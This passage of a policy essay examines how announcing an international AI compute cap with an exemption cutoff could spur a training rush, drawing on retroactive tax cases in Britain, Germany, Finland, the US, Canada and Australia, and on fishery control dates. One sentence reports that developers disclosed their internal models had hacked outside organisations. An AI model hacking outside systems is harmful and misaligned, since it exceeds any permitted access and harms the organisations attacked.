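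With an announcement cutoff, neither country could keep a lead it built during the talks, provided the final treaty kept that date. But each would still have to worry that if the treaty failed, holding back would leave it behind with no treaty to protect it. No cutoff date can remove that worry. Doing so would take a separate promise by both countries not to train above the cap while they negotiate, and some way to check that they kept it.

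The country that is ahead will usually want an early date, and its rival a later one that leaves time to catch up. They may still agree if the lead is small. An informal forum post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, compares the situation to SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks, and argues that the Soviet Union, slightly behind at the start, still preferred a freeze to an unlimited race. China might choose similarly if it were six months behind. It would be less likely to do so after a long gap in which the United States had used its larger clusters, so the leader may get an early date more easily if it asks before its lead grows.

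### When public talks hold developers back

Public talks can also make developers more cautious. In some states, power companies needed regulators' advance approval for their plans to comply with the acid-rain limits. Di Maria and colleagues found that companies in those states moved to cleaner coal before the limits applied, apparently out of caution. A developer who needs a government's approval for something else, such as a power connection for a new data centre, might be similarly reluctant to defy a cap under negotiation.

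Publicity may restrain companies even without any formal approval. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that transparency gives companies less reason to advance their models' abilities and makes serious violations easy to notice. But recent experience suggests that the resulting caution can be brief. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after disclosing in July 2026 that their internal models had hacked outside organisations, then largely restarted it.

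A developer might also hold back to avoid provoking the cap. Barnett (2024), in *A Run on Fossil Fuel?*, models a restriction on fossil fuels that arrives at an unknown date and becomes more likely as the climate warms. If people expect the change to come from better technology, producers speed up production, which he calls a run. If they expect a costly tax, producers cut back to postpone it, in a "reverse run". The AI equivalent would be a developer cancelling a large model because it might frighten governments into agreeing to the cap.

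That restraint depends on producers considering how they affect the date themselves. A company that is one of many gets all the profit from a large model but bears only part of the harm if the model brings the cap closer, so it has little reason to hold back alone. Barnett's oil data also point to a run. When events made a shift away from fossil fuels more likely, production rose and prices fell, although the effect was statistically significant only for 2009–2019. For AI, a reverse run seems plausible only if there are very few frontier developers or if they can coordinate.

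The prospect of a cap could also discourage investment. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models a slowly rising carbon price that everyone foresees. In the model, owners of fossil fuels bring forward only a little extraction, while spending on exploration falls sharply. Investors in AI might likewise hesitate to pay for a data centre that will open after the cap begins. They would have less to fear than an oil company with an unopened field, because under a cap like MIRI's the chips could still run existing models. Cancelling a future data centre also doesn't affect the chips already installed. Reluctance to invest can therefore limit the largest runs in a gap of several years, but it can't prevent a rush that takes a few days or months.

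### Rumours of an announcement

If developers expect the cutoff to fall on announcement day, they have a reason to hurry before the announcement. The calculation is like the earlier one. Let r be the chance that governments announce such a cap and it takes effect, and s the chance that the developer finishes first. If developers trust the cutoff to survive, hurrying pays when

rsV > c

With V at $10 billion and c at $1 billion, r times s has to exceed 10 percent for hurrying to be worthwhile. If r is 20 percent, the developer hurries as long as it has a better than even chance of finishing in time. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the run can take a few hours or days, so the developer may well have that chance. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about ten months, so only an early rumour would help. Developers wouldn't know the exact cap from a rumour, which is another reason to train the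 largest model they can finish.

Markets do react this early. In the Waxman-Markey case, an earlier study dated Senator Lindsey Graham's withdrawal of support to Monday, 26 April 2010. Norman and Schlenker report that the betting odds had already fallen by five percentage points on the Saturday before and another five on the Sunday. They also found that oil prices tended to be lower in months when American newspapers wrote more about international climate negotiations, even though there was often no particular law to react to.

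One answer is to keep the plan secret until the cutoff has passed. A finance ministry can do this with a tax because few people need to know. A treaty involves at least two governments, and they would need technical advice on where to set the cap, probably from people who work with the developers. A leak would help the best-connected companies most. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the draft. More realistically, two leaders could agree privately on just the threshold and the date, announce both at once, and negotiate the rest in public. Even so, reporters and developers would know when the leaders were due to meet.

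It is also rather late to keep plans for an AI cap secret. Axios reported that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. A cap announced after that would surprise few developers, even if its details surprised more of them.

The other answer is to choose a date that has already passed when governments announce it. Nobody can then train a model to meet it. If governments keep the choice of date to themselves, a developer who hears a rumour also can't tell whether finishing next month would be soon enough, so s is low and hurrying is unlikely to be worthwhile. A past date works better than secrecy because it still works after a leak, as long as the date falls before the leak. Negotiators also know roughly which models they are exempting.

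However, a past date can exclude models whose developers had no warning. In the earlier example, a cutoff in July of year 1 would have excluded model A, which its developer finished that August, before anyone had announced talks. Its owner and customers would have good reason to fight the date, and each such case lowers q. Governments should therefore set the date no earlier than the first rumours that a developer could have acted on. They would also do better to exempt only models released to the public by that date, because a developer can't backdate a public release as it could its private training records.

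## Tax changes that apply from the day they are announced

Announcing a tax rise creates a similar rush, because parliament may need months to pass the law and anyone who can bring a sale or payment forward has a reason to do so before the rate goes up. Finance ministers therefore often make the change apply from the day they announce it, before the law passes. A compute cap with its cutoff on the announcement date would work in much the same way, and there is a long record of how people and courts respond to such tax changes.

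### A vote on Budget day

The British government needs Parliament's consent to collect a tax it has announced, but for a few months a vote of the House of Commons alone is enough.

On Budget day, a minister can ask the House of Commons to give the government's tax proposals provisional effect at once. Under the standing order, the minister doesn't have to give notice and MPs vote without a debate (UK Parliament, 2022). MPs then debate the Budget and pass a separate resolution for each change. Under the *Provisional Collection of Taxes Act 1968*, a resolution has the force of law if it declares that this is "expedient in the public interest".

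The *Provisional Collection of Taxes Act 1968* now gives the government thirty sitting days after that to get a bill through second reading, the Commons' first vote on a bill. Even if the bill meets that deadline, the resolution lapses after seven months. If no Act has passed by then, the government has to repay the tax it collected under the resolution.

The procedure covers income tax, corporation tax, VAT and a list of smaller taxes. A resolution can renew, change or abolish an existing tax, but it can't create a new one. So even the unusually quick British system lets ministers act before legislation passes only on taxes Parliament has already accepted, whereas a compute cap would be new almost everywhere.

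Some tax changes are too urgent to wait for a Budget. HMRC, the British tax authority, found that large businesses were passing leased machinery through a circle of contrived deals over three or four weeks to claim the same tax relief twice. *Tackling tax avoidance* (HM Treasury, 2011) reports that a minister stopped this on 9 March 2011 with a written statement to Parliament. Parliament doesn't vote on written statements, so companies had only the government's word that a later law would apply from that day, though that word carried weight because the government had a majority.

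The Treasury published a protocol on when ministers may make a tax change apply from the day they announce it. According to Tax Journal's *Retrospective tax legislation*, they must expect the immediate change to prevent a significant loss of revenue, and they must have significant new information about the risk or its size. Changes that take effect before they are announced are to be "wholly exceptional". Tax Journal reported that by the spring of 2012 the Treasury had nevertheless announced retrospective legislation against two schemes it called "highly abusive". The journal warned that even occasional backdating could harm Britain's reputation as a place to do business.

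### Paying school fees early

The Labour Party promised during the 2024 election campaign to charge VAT on private school fees, and won the election on 4 July. On 29 July the new government announced that the standard rate of 20 percent would apply from 1 January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). It published draft legislation and took comments until 15 September.

Parents could have avoided the tax by paying early. When a school takes payment before it teaches, VAT law normally goes by the date of payment, so a parent who paid in December 2024 for lessons in 2026 would have owed nothing extra. To prevent this, the government added an anti-forestalling rule, which applies a coming measure to transactions that people bring forward to escape it. The rule covered any invoice or payment between 29 July and 30 October 2024 for a term starting in January 2025 or later. In *Paying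 School Fees in Advance*, on the HMRC community forum, a parent quoted the official wording, under which VAT on such a payment would be due "on the first day of that term". The changes took effect on 30 October, the day of the Budget.

A parent who paid £6,000 in school fees on 1 August for the spring term broke no law, but another £1,200 in VAT still fell due when term began, as it would have if the parent had waited. The government didn't need to forbid early payment because paying early no longer avoided the tax. If a compute cap set its exemption cutoff at the announcement date, developers could likewise keep training until the cap applied, but they would not gain an exemption by hurrying.

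Parliament didn't finish passing the legislation until March 2025, nearly eight months after the date from which it applied to payments, so parents had to decide in August based on a draft.

The rule also missed some of the rush to pay fees early. Labour's plan had been public since before the election, and Tax Insider's *The introduction of VAT on private school fees* points out that a number of schools had already offered advance payment before 29 July. Parents who paid before that date kept the exemption, provided they had earmarked the money properly. To tax those payments, the government would have had to choose a date before its own announcement, which the protocol discourages.

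### Notices from the US Treasury

In the United States, Congress passes tax statutes, and the Treasury and its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), write regulations to fill in the detail. Under section 7805(b) of the tax code, as published on govinfo, a regulation can't apply to a tax period that ended before the earliest of several dates. They include the day the IRS files the regulation or a proposed version of it, and the day it issues a public notice "substantially describing" what the regulation will contain.

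Suppose the IRS issues such a notice in October 2026 and the final regulation in 2029. The regulation can apply to the 2026 tax year because that year hadn't ended when the notice came out. As the section is worded, the regulation could even cover a deal made in January 2026, nine months before the notice.

Exceptions let the IRS go back further. One covers regulations issued within 18 months of the statute they implement, as Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) shows, and another covers regulations against abuse. The section also sets no deadline for the regulation meant to follow a notice. Because taxpayers can wait years for that regulation, an American notice is a closer parallel to a treaty under negotiation than a British Budget resolution, which lapses after seven months.

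*Carrying Out Agency Threats*, a post from the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises this power because taxpayers "must always conduct their affairs under a cloud of uncertainty". It discusses regulations that the IRS had threatened to backdate but then issued for the future only, and explains the decision by how much their content had changed from the proposal. If so, the IRS dropped the early date because its warning no longer matched the final rule.

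### What the announcement has to settle

Taxpayers can act on an announcement only if they can work out from it what they will owe. British Budget resolutions are precise enough for this. For example, one in Royal London's *Budget 2025 resolutions* (2025) raises a tax on dividends by replacing "8.75%" with "10.75%" in a named section of a named Act, so an investor can calculate the new tax the same day.

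An announcement that stated only "10²⁴ FLOP" would leave owners of existing models guessing how further training counts. Aguirre would include the model's original training in the total, while MIRI's draft gives the owner a small new allowance. The announcement would also have to define the qualifying event. In practice, covering both points probably means publishing the draft article on the same day, as the British government did with its VAT changes.

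The American phrase is a useful guide if the cap changes after it is announced. Suppose governments announce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP with an immediate cutoff, and then adopt one of 10²⁴. A developer who trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in between had good reason to think it would be legal, because the announcement hadn't "substantially described" a rule against it. The treaty could keep the announcement date as the cutoff for models above 10²⁵ FLOP and use the adoption date for those between the two figures. If the cap rises instead, this problem doesn't arise, because the treaty permits the models in between. Negotiators who expect to bargain over the cap would therefore do better to announce the lowest one they might agree on, although some developers would then avoid training models that turn out to be legal.

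The cutoff date needs the same care, and it should leave people no time to act between the announcement and the change. If a government announces on Thursday that a tax break will end next Tuesday, people have a reason to sign contracts by Monday. Germany made nearly this mistake in 1996.

People also have to believe that the announcer can deliver. A finance minister with a majority normally controls both whether the measure takes effect (p in the previous section) and whether its date survives (q). A high p without a high q would only encourage a rush. Even so, governments sometimes announce taxes that they never enact.

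### German ships

In the 1990s, German tax law let the owner of a merchant ship write off up to 40 percent of its cost in special depreciation over five years. Shipping companies financed new vessels by selling shares to investors who wanted the deductions. The government came to think the subsidy made no economic sense, and on 25 April 1996 it published a programme of reforms that would end the special depreciation for ships ordered after 30 April.

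More orders followed in those few days. One company signed with a shipyard in Taiwan on 30 April, the last day, for a container ship costing about $32.2 million. The government's June bill kept the announced cutoff. But the new contracts would have cost the state tax revenue for years, so the finance committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, discussed moving the cutoff back to 1 January, which would have affected contracts signed almost four months before the announcement. The committee chose 25 April, the day of the announcement, at the finance minister's suggestion. The Bundestag passed the law on 7 November.

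The company complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, or BVerfG) that it had relied on the government's own date. It lost in December 1997 (2 BvR 882/97, reprinted in full in Haufe's *Rückwirkende Abschaffung steuerlicher Begünstigung von Schiffbauverträgen*). The judges accepted that people may normally rely on the old law until parliament's final vote, which would have protected contracts up to November. They made an exception because people can defeat a new law by signing contracts while parliament is still passing it, and parliament needs some way to win what the judges described as a race against contracts made at short notice. When the company signed, it knew the relief was going to end. It could have waited, or written a right of withdrawal into the contract.

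The judges also held that the promise of 30 April protected nobody, because only parliament could set the date and the government had just stated what it intended to propose.

One judge dissented, and two divisions of Germany's highest tax court also had doubts about the earlier date. The judge argued that the government, by naming 30 April, had confirmed that the old law would hold until then. Abolishing the relief would raise only about 75 million marks a year, which he thought too little to justify breaking that assurance. He added that the earlier date couldn't have influenced the contracts it covered, because the companies had already signed them by November.

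Moving a cutoff date back can't stop a rush that has already happened. It can only make the next group of investors hesitate, while making them trust the government's announcements less. The government could have avoided the whole dispute by announcing on 25 April that the relief ended that day.

### Finnish stock options

In April 1994 the directors of a Finnish company subscribed to a loan that carried stock options. The law then taxed the profits as capital gains, at 25 percent. On 16 September the government introduced a bill to tax such profits as salary from 1995. The directors weren't supposed to sell their options until later, but in October the company's board changed the terms to allow earlier sales. The directors made about €3.2 million.

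Other companies were doing the same. The European Court of Human Rights' *S.B. and Others v. Finland* (2004), a later case on the same law, describes what happened in parliament. On 3 November the finance minister raised the possibility of backdating the bill. On 9 December the finance committee reported that companies were making "strenuous efforts" to bring their options forward, and that the existing law against tax evasion wouldn't stop them. The committee proposed applying the new tax at once wherever a board had allowed early sales after 16 September. Parliament adopted the change on 21 December.

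The committee kept the lower rate for what it called "pure" cases, where the original terms allowed a sale in 1994 or the company had agreed before 16 September to an early sale. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court later ruled in favour of a taxpayer who, like the others, had sold in October 1994, because the board had permitted the sale before 16 September.

The directors argued that the law violated their right to property. In *M.A. and Others v. Finland* (2003) the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint as "manifestly ill-founded" without a full hearing. It held that the directors had no protected expectation that the tax rate would stay the same until their options came due. The backdating mainly served to stop companies from escaping the change, and the judges didn't find that unreasonable. They added that they might have taken a different view if Finland had backdated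 the tax for the pure cases too.

These directors lost out by hurrying, even before tax. If they had kept the options until December 1998, as the original terms required, the options would have been worth about €32 million, ten times what they got.

The second group of directors worked for a company whose general manager had heard about the planned change before the government introduced the bill. A memorandum dated 5 September recorded his decision that the stock options should be given up. The annual report said the board had approved his decision, but didn't say when. The Finnish courts held that his decision didn't count as permission to sell early, and they found no proof that the board had given permission before 16 September. The nine directors paid the higher tax, about €1.26 million more in total. An AI developer whose internal record of when it finished training is undated could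 likewise fail to prove that it met the cutoff.

### An American executor

Neither of these laws reached back beyond the day people had warning. In *United States v. Carlton* the US Supreme Court went further.

In October 1986 Congress created a tax deduction for estates that sold a company's shares to its employees' stock ownership plan. Legislators wanted to encourage owners to pass their companies on to the workers, but the law didn't require the dead person to have owned the shares. Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, noticed this and on 10 December 1986 bought 1.5 million shares in MCI, a telephone company, for $11,206,000. Two days later he sold them to MCI's employee plan for $10,575,000. He lost $631,000 on the shares and cut the estate's tax by about $2.5 million.

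The IRS announced on 5 January 1987 that it would allow the deduction only for shares the deceased had owned. Congress passed an amendment imposing that limit on 22 December 1987 and made it apply as if it had been in the original law. Carlton had to pay the tax with interest and also lost the $631,000.

An appeals court sided with him because he had no warning and had reasonably relied on the law. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), with Justice Blackmun writing that "tax legislation is not a promise." The Court asked only whether the backdating served a legitimate purpose by rational means. Congress had expected the deduction to cost $300 million over five years, then learnt that it could cost up to $7 billion. The Court found that correcting this was legitimate, that Congress had acted promptly, and that the backdating covered a modest period.

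Carlton had finished his transaction before the change was announced, so preventing a rush wasn't the reason for applying it to him. The IRS notice in January presumably stopped other executors from copying him during the year that Congress took to act.

All the justices agreed on the result, but two of the separate opinions are critical. Justice O'Connor noted that the Court had upheld retroactive federal taxes only when they reached back a short time, by one month in two cases and ten months in another. Justice Scalia called the treatment of Carlton "harsh and oppressive" and agreed with the outcome only because he thought the Constitution offered no protection of this kind. He considered it important whether the law changed after someone had relied on it, but not how soon after. He suggested that Congress could have refunded what people had spent in reliance on the old deduction.

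| | Public warning | Taxpayer acted | Legislature voted | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, ship contracts | 25 April 1996 | 30 April 1996 | 7 November 1996 | 25 April 1996 |
| Finland, stock options | 16 September 1994 | October 1994 | 21 December 1994 | 16 September 1994 |
| United States, Carlton | 5 January 1987 | 10–12 December 1986 | 22 December 1987 | October 1986 |

On this evidence, a cutoff on the announcement date is fairly safe in court if the announcement is clear and the law follows within months. An earlier cutoff can survive too, but Carlton had exploited an obvious mistake. The developer of model A in the earlier example did nothing comparable, since it finished the model before anyone announced talks.

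### Whether anyone should be able to rely on old law

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether people like Carlton deserve protection. Michael Graetz, in *Legal Transitions* (1977), argued that the line between retroactive laws and ordinary ones is much less sharp than it looks. If a government announces a tax on the interest from its bonds starting next year, nobody calls the tax retroactive, but the price of existing bonds falls today and people who bought them last year lose money. Any change in the law hurts some people who planned around the old one. Graetz thought investors should expect laws to change, as they expect markets to, and that when the losses are large, governments should delay or phase in a reform rather than permanently exempt existing holdings.

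Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that when the government protects people from the effects of reform, they stop considering how likely reform is and invest too much in things it will make undesirable.

Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to train and earns $1.5 billion if its developer may keep using it, and there is an even chance of a cap. With a guaranteed exemption, the developer expects a profit of $500 million and trains the model. Without one, it expects to earn $750 million, which is less than the training cost, so it doesn't train the model. If the cap's supporters are right about the danger, not training it is also better for everyone else. On Kaplow's argument, the possibility of losing the model is useful because it makes the developer take the chance of a cap into account.

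His argument assumes that the reform is good. If governments introduce a cap by mistake and the models were harmless, developers who held back in anticipation gave up something valuable without any benefit. It also assumes that developers can judge how likely reform is. A start-up with one model can't spread the risk of reform the way an investor in many companies can.

Kyle Logue's reply, in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment* (1996), concerns cases where the government asked people to invest. Suppose a $100 subsidy would be enough to encourage a certain kind of investment. If investors think there is a one in five chance that the government will take the money back after they invest, it has to offer $125 to have the same effect. Keeping such promises saves the government money in the long run. Scalia made a similar complaint about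 "bait-and-switch taxation".

It isn't obvious that governments have made AI developers a promise like this. No government has offered a reward for training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could point to subsidies for its data centre, or to President Trump's vow in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI. But under the German judges' reasoning, such a statement would protect nobody, because a president can't decide what the legislature will do. Logue's argument is stronger once the treaty exists. If governments exempt certain models and later withdraw the exemption, developers will trust the next exemption less and be less willing to give up anything in return for it.

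Another objection, which doesn't depend on costs, is that people should be able to find out what the law is and plan their lives by it, and they can't if a legislature changes the rules afterwards. American Banker's *Supreme Court upholds Congress authority to pass retroactive tax laws* reported that more than forty legislators supported a brief making this argument in the Carlton case. The brief called retroactive taxation contrary to "the 'rule of law'". The German court started from the same principle and described the reliability of the legal order as a basic condition of a free constitution.

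But German law treats two kinds of backdating differently. A law that imposes a duty for a period already over is nearly always unconstitutional, but legislators have much more latitude to impose a duty only from now on, even if it depends on something people did earlier. A compute cap with an early cutoff would be of this second kind. It would use the training date to decide who may keep running their models from July of year 5, but it wouldn't punish anyone for having trained a model in year 3. Negotiators should attach penalties only to use after the application date, because constitutions and human rights treaties generally forbid retroactive criminal law outright.

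Even the milder kind of retroactive change has limits. In BVerfG (2010), the German court held that a cut in tax relief on compensation for lost income had partly violated the protection of reliance. One reason the shipping company lost also would not apply to an AI developer. The judges in its case wrote that a tax break isn't property, because nobody acquires it through work or capital. A developer does acquire a model through work and capital, so it could argue that a ban on using the model takes away its property. Courts might then examine the cutoff date more closely than they do in tax cases.

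### From taxes to trained models

A British chancellor needs one vote in a chamber that the government's own party usually controls, while leaders who announce a compute cap would need every required state to ratify the treaty. If each state has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, a treaty that needs two ratifications has an 81 percent chance of taking effect, and one that needs ten has a 35 percent chance.

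This weakens an announced cutoff less than one might expect, because a developer who thinks the treaty will probably fail also has less reason to hurry. With the previous section's figures for V and c, and L at zero, developers stop hurrying if they think the date has at least an 88 percent chance of surviving in the treaty that needs two states, or at least a 71 percent chance in the treaty that needs ten. Legislatures also usually vote on a finished text, so they can reject the treaty but can't easily change one date in it.

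The date is at risk earlier, while governments are still writing the text. A chancellor doesn't have to negotiate with taxpayers, but in treaty talks each government speaks partly for its own developers, and one whose companies have trained strong models since the announcement will want a later date. The German episode suggests that a rush can also lead to an earlier date, since the finance committee moved the date earlier because so many people had used the extra days. But the German legislators were all trying to protect the same budget. In talks between the United States and China, the country that had rushed would have to agree to the earlier date.

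Finland took three months to get from its cutoff date to the final vote, Germany six and a half, and the United States fourteen in the Carlton case. START I took forty months to take effect, even counting only from its signature. A gap that long always includes at least one American congressional election, and a developer can reasonably hope that the next politicians will see things differently. Courts that were reassured by a "modest period" of backdating might not be reassured by three or four years, although a developer who had clear notice throughout would get less sympathy than Carlton did.

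Tax changes and a compute cap differ most in how easily the government can put things right afterwards. Tax paid late, with interest, is nearly as good as tax paid on time. HMRC could collect VAT in January on fees that parents had paid in August without leaving the public finances worse off. If a budget measure fails, the government can refund the money. But a government that orders a developer to stop using a model can't undo what people have already done with it, and may not be able to stop further use if anyone has copied the weights.

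Switching off every copy wouldn't remove all the benefit. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones (distillation). The developer of model C could spend its year and a half using the model to produce training data, and then train a much better model below the cap, which the treaty would still allow. Negotiators could disqualify models trained on the output of non-exempt ones, but inspectors would find it hard to tell where a set of training data came from.

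Governments could at least use taxes to take back the earnings. In the previous section's example, with p at 0.3, a developer who could earn a net $2 billion before withdrawing a model was deterred only if the date had at least an 83 percent chance of being kept. If governments also said on announcement day that they would later tax away any such profit from models that miss the cutoff, and developers believed them, a 67 percent chance would be enough. Each country could pass such a law without waiting for the treaty, and the tax cases suggest that courts would accept one that followed soon after the announcement.

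## When an announced rule is delayed, changed or dropped

The court cases in the previous section all concerned laws that legislatures passed within a year of the announcement. Other announced measures arrive years late, in a different form, or not at all. People who believed the announcement can then end up worse off than people who ignored it, and they will be less likely to believe the next date a government announces.

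### A Canadian tax increase

When Canadians sell an asset at a profit, part of the profit counts as taxable income. On 16 April 2024 the federal budget proposed raising that share, called the inclusion rate, from one half to two thirds. Department of Finance Canada's *Capital Gains Inclusion Rate* (2024) explains that, from 25 June 2024, the higher rate would apply to all gains of companies and trusts, and to individuals' gains above C$250,000 a year.

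That left owners ten weeks to sell at the old rate. Suppose a company held shares with a gain of C$900,000 and paid 50 percent tax on the taxable part of the gain. It would owe C$225,000 if it sold before 25 June and C$300,000 afterwards, a difference of C$75,000. If it had planned to keep the shares for another three years, selling early would also mean paying the C$225,000 three years sooner, which would cost about C$35,000 in interest at 5 percent. Selling early would therefore be worthwhile only if the increase had at least a 47 percent chance of becoming law and lasting until the planned sale.

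Many advisers would have put the odds higher than that in June. The House of Commons approved a motion for the change on 11 June, according to Osler's *Canadian capital gains tax increase to take effect June 25* (2024), and the opposition Conservatives, who voted against it, hadn't said whether they would repeal the change. The government tabled a revised motion on 23 September. Canada has long applied tax measures as soon as the government tables such a motion, according to a minister's answer published on openparliament.ca. The tax agency therefore said in November that it would start administering the higher rate, and it updated its forms.

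But Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025 before any Act had passed, so the motion lapsed, as the accounting firm EY explained to clients. On 31 January, Department of Finance Canada's *Government of Canada announces deferral in implementation of change to capital gains* (2025) announced that the start would move from 25 June 2024 to 1 January 2026. The tax agency went back to the old rate. Reuters' *Canada cancels controversial capital gains tax increase* (2025) reported that on 21 March the new prime minister, Mark Carney, dropped the increase, which a government of his own party had proposed.

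Owners who had sold after 25 June therefore owed tax at the old rate, and the agency could correct any return that used the higher one. Those who had sold before 25 June got nothing back, because they had paid the right amount of tax, but they had paid it sooner than they needed to and on assets they might have preferred to keep. There seems to be no published estimate of how many people sold early. It would be hard to make one from the 2024 tax returns, which would reflect both early sales and a rising stock market.

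A finance ministry may not mind a rush like this, since it brings in revenue early, but policymakers drafting a compute cap would. Applying the higher rate from budget day would have prevented the rush, but Canadians would still have had to plan for eleven months around a tax that never became law.

### A date that only Congress could set

In a corporate inversion, an American company merges with a smaller foreign one and moves its legal home abroad, where taxes are lower. In July 2014 the Treasury Secretary, Jacob Lew, asked Congress to stop the practice immediately and to make the law "retroactive to May 2014" (quoted in Smith, 2014, *Treasury's Lew urges immediate action from Congress to stop inversions*). Since May had already passed, no company could hurry to beat the date. But several large mergers were pending. City A.M.'s *US Treasury boss Jack Lew pens attack on tax inversions* mentions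 two, AbbVie's purchase of the drug maker Shire and Medtronic's purchase of the medical device maker Covidien.

Lew couldn't set the date himself. He needed Congress to pass a law, which required votes from the Republicans who controlled the House of Representatives. Orrin Hatch (2014), the most senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, replied on 17 July by asking the administration to take the national debt seriously. Lew repeated his appeal in a newspaper article, *Close the Tax Loophole on Inversions* (2014). Congress never passed the law.

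Companies kept making deals. In August Burger King announced a merger with Tim Hortons that would move its headquarters to Canada. According to *Treasury Secretary Lew Speaks on Inversions* (2014), a speech summary by the trade association SIFMA, Lew said the pace of deals had picked up in recent months. He also said the administration would act on its own, although it couldn't achieve as much as a new law would.

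On 22 September the Treasury issued a notice that removed some of the tax benefits for inversions completed from that day on. AbbVie abandoned its takeover the next month and paid Shire about $1.6 billion for breaking the agreement. Medtronic changed how it financed its purchase and completed it in January 2015.

So a date that the Treasury could only request had little visible effect, while a later, narrower one that it could impose stopped one of the biggest deals. This is weak evidence, because AbbVie may have been having doubts already. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which a company weighs both the chance that the rule is adopted and the chance that its date survives. A president who announces a cutoff for a treaty that the Senate has to approve is in much the same position as Lew was in July.

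### Australia's backlog

Australian governments have often announced tax changes by press release and written the law later. When a new government took office in 2013, officials told it that 96 announced tax and pension changes had never become law, one of them dating from March 2001. Australian Treasury's *Restoring integrity in the Australian tax system* (2013) lists the 92 that remained after the government had dealt with four in other bills. The government decided 28 of these at once and reviewed the other 64. Australian Treasury's *Integrity restored to Australia's taxation system* (2013) gives the results.

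| Outcome | November 2013 | After the review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Go ahead with changes | 3 | – | 3 |
| Drop | 7 | 48 | 55 |

The government dropped 60 percent of the backlog. The backlog excluded announcements that had quickly become law, so the 60 percent doesn't mean that most Australian tax announcements fail. But once an announcement has gone unlegislated for years and a new party is in power, people have good reason to doubt it will become law.

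Meanwhile, taxpayers had to choose between following the existing law and following the announced one. The Australian Taxation Office's *Administrative treatment of retrospective legislation* gives guidance on the consequences of each choice. Where an announced change would favour taxpayers, the office often said it wouldn't spend resources enforcing the existing law against people who had already followed the announced one. It reasonably assumed that the legislation would follow.

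When the promised law didn't follow, people who had relied on the announcement needed protection. Australian Treasury's *Protection for discontinued announced measures* (2014) sets out the conditions. A taxpayer must have relied on the announcement reasonably and in good faith, and must have filed the return, or done whatever the announcement covered, before the government dropped the measure on 14 December 2013. In one example, a natural disaster affected Bronwyn in December 2012, and she cut her taxable gain by $30,000 because the previous government had promised relief for disaster victims. The relief never became law, but the tax office is not allowed to add the $30,000 back. Parliament enacted the protection in June 2014, in Schedule 2 of Parliament of Australia's *Tax and Superannuation Laws Amendment (2014 Measures No. 2) Act 2014* (2014).

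The government also promised refunds to people who had paid extra tax under announcements that it was now dropping. There is no equivalent remedy for a dropped compute cap, because a developer who held back for it would have lost months of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, and nobody could give it that time back. The protection for people like Bronwyn is easier to copy, because it covers someone who did what an announcement appeared to allow. A developer would be in that position if it trained a model below the announced cap and the final cap was lower.

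### The Senate's six-month rule

Australia's Senate had tried to limit such delays 25 years earlier. In November 1988 it considered a tax bill that would apply from 4 February 1985, the day of the press release announcing it. The opposition and a smaller party, the Australian Democrats, outvoted the government and moved the starting date to 31 August 1988, according to the Australian Senate's *For the sitting period 1 to 10 November 1988* (1988). The new date was 43 months later, slightly longer than START I took from signature to entry into force.

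The Senate then adopted a general rule, quoted in the Australian Senate's *Retrospective Application of Taxation Laws* (1999). If the government announces a tax change by press release, it has six months to introduce the bill or publish a draft. If it misses that deadline, the Senate will amend the bill to replace the announced start date with one no earlier than the day the bill was introduced or the draft was published.

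The rule leaves a lot of room for delay because it sets a deadline for a draft but not for the vote. A government that never produces a bill faces no penalty, which helps explain how 96 announcements accumulated after 1988. The Senate can also waive the rule. In 1999 a committee considering a bill that had missed the deadline recommended only that the government give "serious consideration" to removing the backdating.

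Another Senate committee has objected in principle to "legislation by press release". REB's *Retrospective CGT bill derided* reports the committee's view that people shouldn't have to arrange their affairs around a minister's announcement when Parliament hasn't changed the law. An expiry date doesn't fully answer this objection, but it limits how long people face the uncertainty.

### Control dates in American fisheries

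American fishery managers face a problem much like the one a compute cap poses. When a fishery has too many boats, the regional council that manages it may restrict it to boats with a record of fishing there. Working out the rules takes years, and a boat owner who hears of the plan can build a record in the meantime. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* reports that "there is often a rush to enter any fishery" for which a new plan is being written.

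Fishery councils announce a control date to warn vessel owners that fishing after that day may not count if the council later restricts access. The warning is not binding. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Dates for Greater Atlantic Region Fisheries* (2015), a council may choose a different date or drop the idea.

The date can fall before or after fishers learn of it. Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of control dates for PFMC fisheries* (2024) lists a notice of 28 October 2014 that set 23 June 2014 as the "new control date" for the Pacific drift gillnet fishery, so boats that had joined over the summer were already too late. In New England, a control date takes effect only when the federal government publishes it. National Fisherman's *New England Council asks NMFS for Northern Gulf of Maine scallop permits* describes a council request that might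 not be published until March, although scallop boats were already switching permits. Massachusetts avoided such a delay in 1992 by setting a date as an emergency measure to prevent "a surge of applicants", according to the state's regulations (2024).

No studies seem to measure whether control dates deter speculative entry. Such a study would be difficult because councils set the dates where they already expect a rush. A fishery with a control date could therefore attract more new boats than one without, even if the date deterred some owners. A boat owner has little to lose by ignoring the warning, since the fish caught in the meantime sell at the normal price. The developer of model C is in a similar position, because it can sell access to the model until the cap applies.

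There is clearer evidence on whether announced control dates led to action. The fisheries service wrote in January 2015 that control dates are "rarely rescinded", though councils sometimes update them. It did not say how many had been updated. Of the fifteen dates on its list for the north-east coast, nine had no action under way, and four of those nine were more than fifteen years old. The oldest, for a fish called ocean pout, dated from September 1996. The service had finished checking which lobster boats qualified in two areas with a 1999 control date. For black sea bass, the council had considered new permit classes and decided against them.

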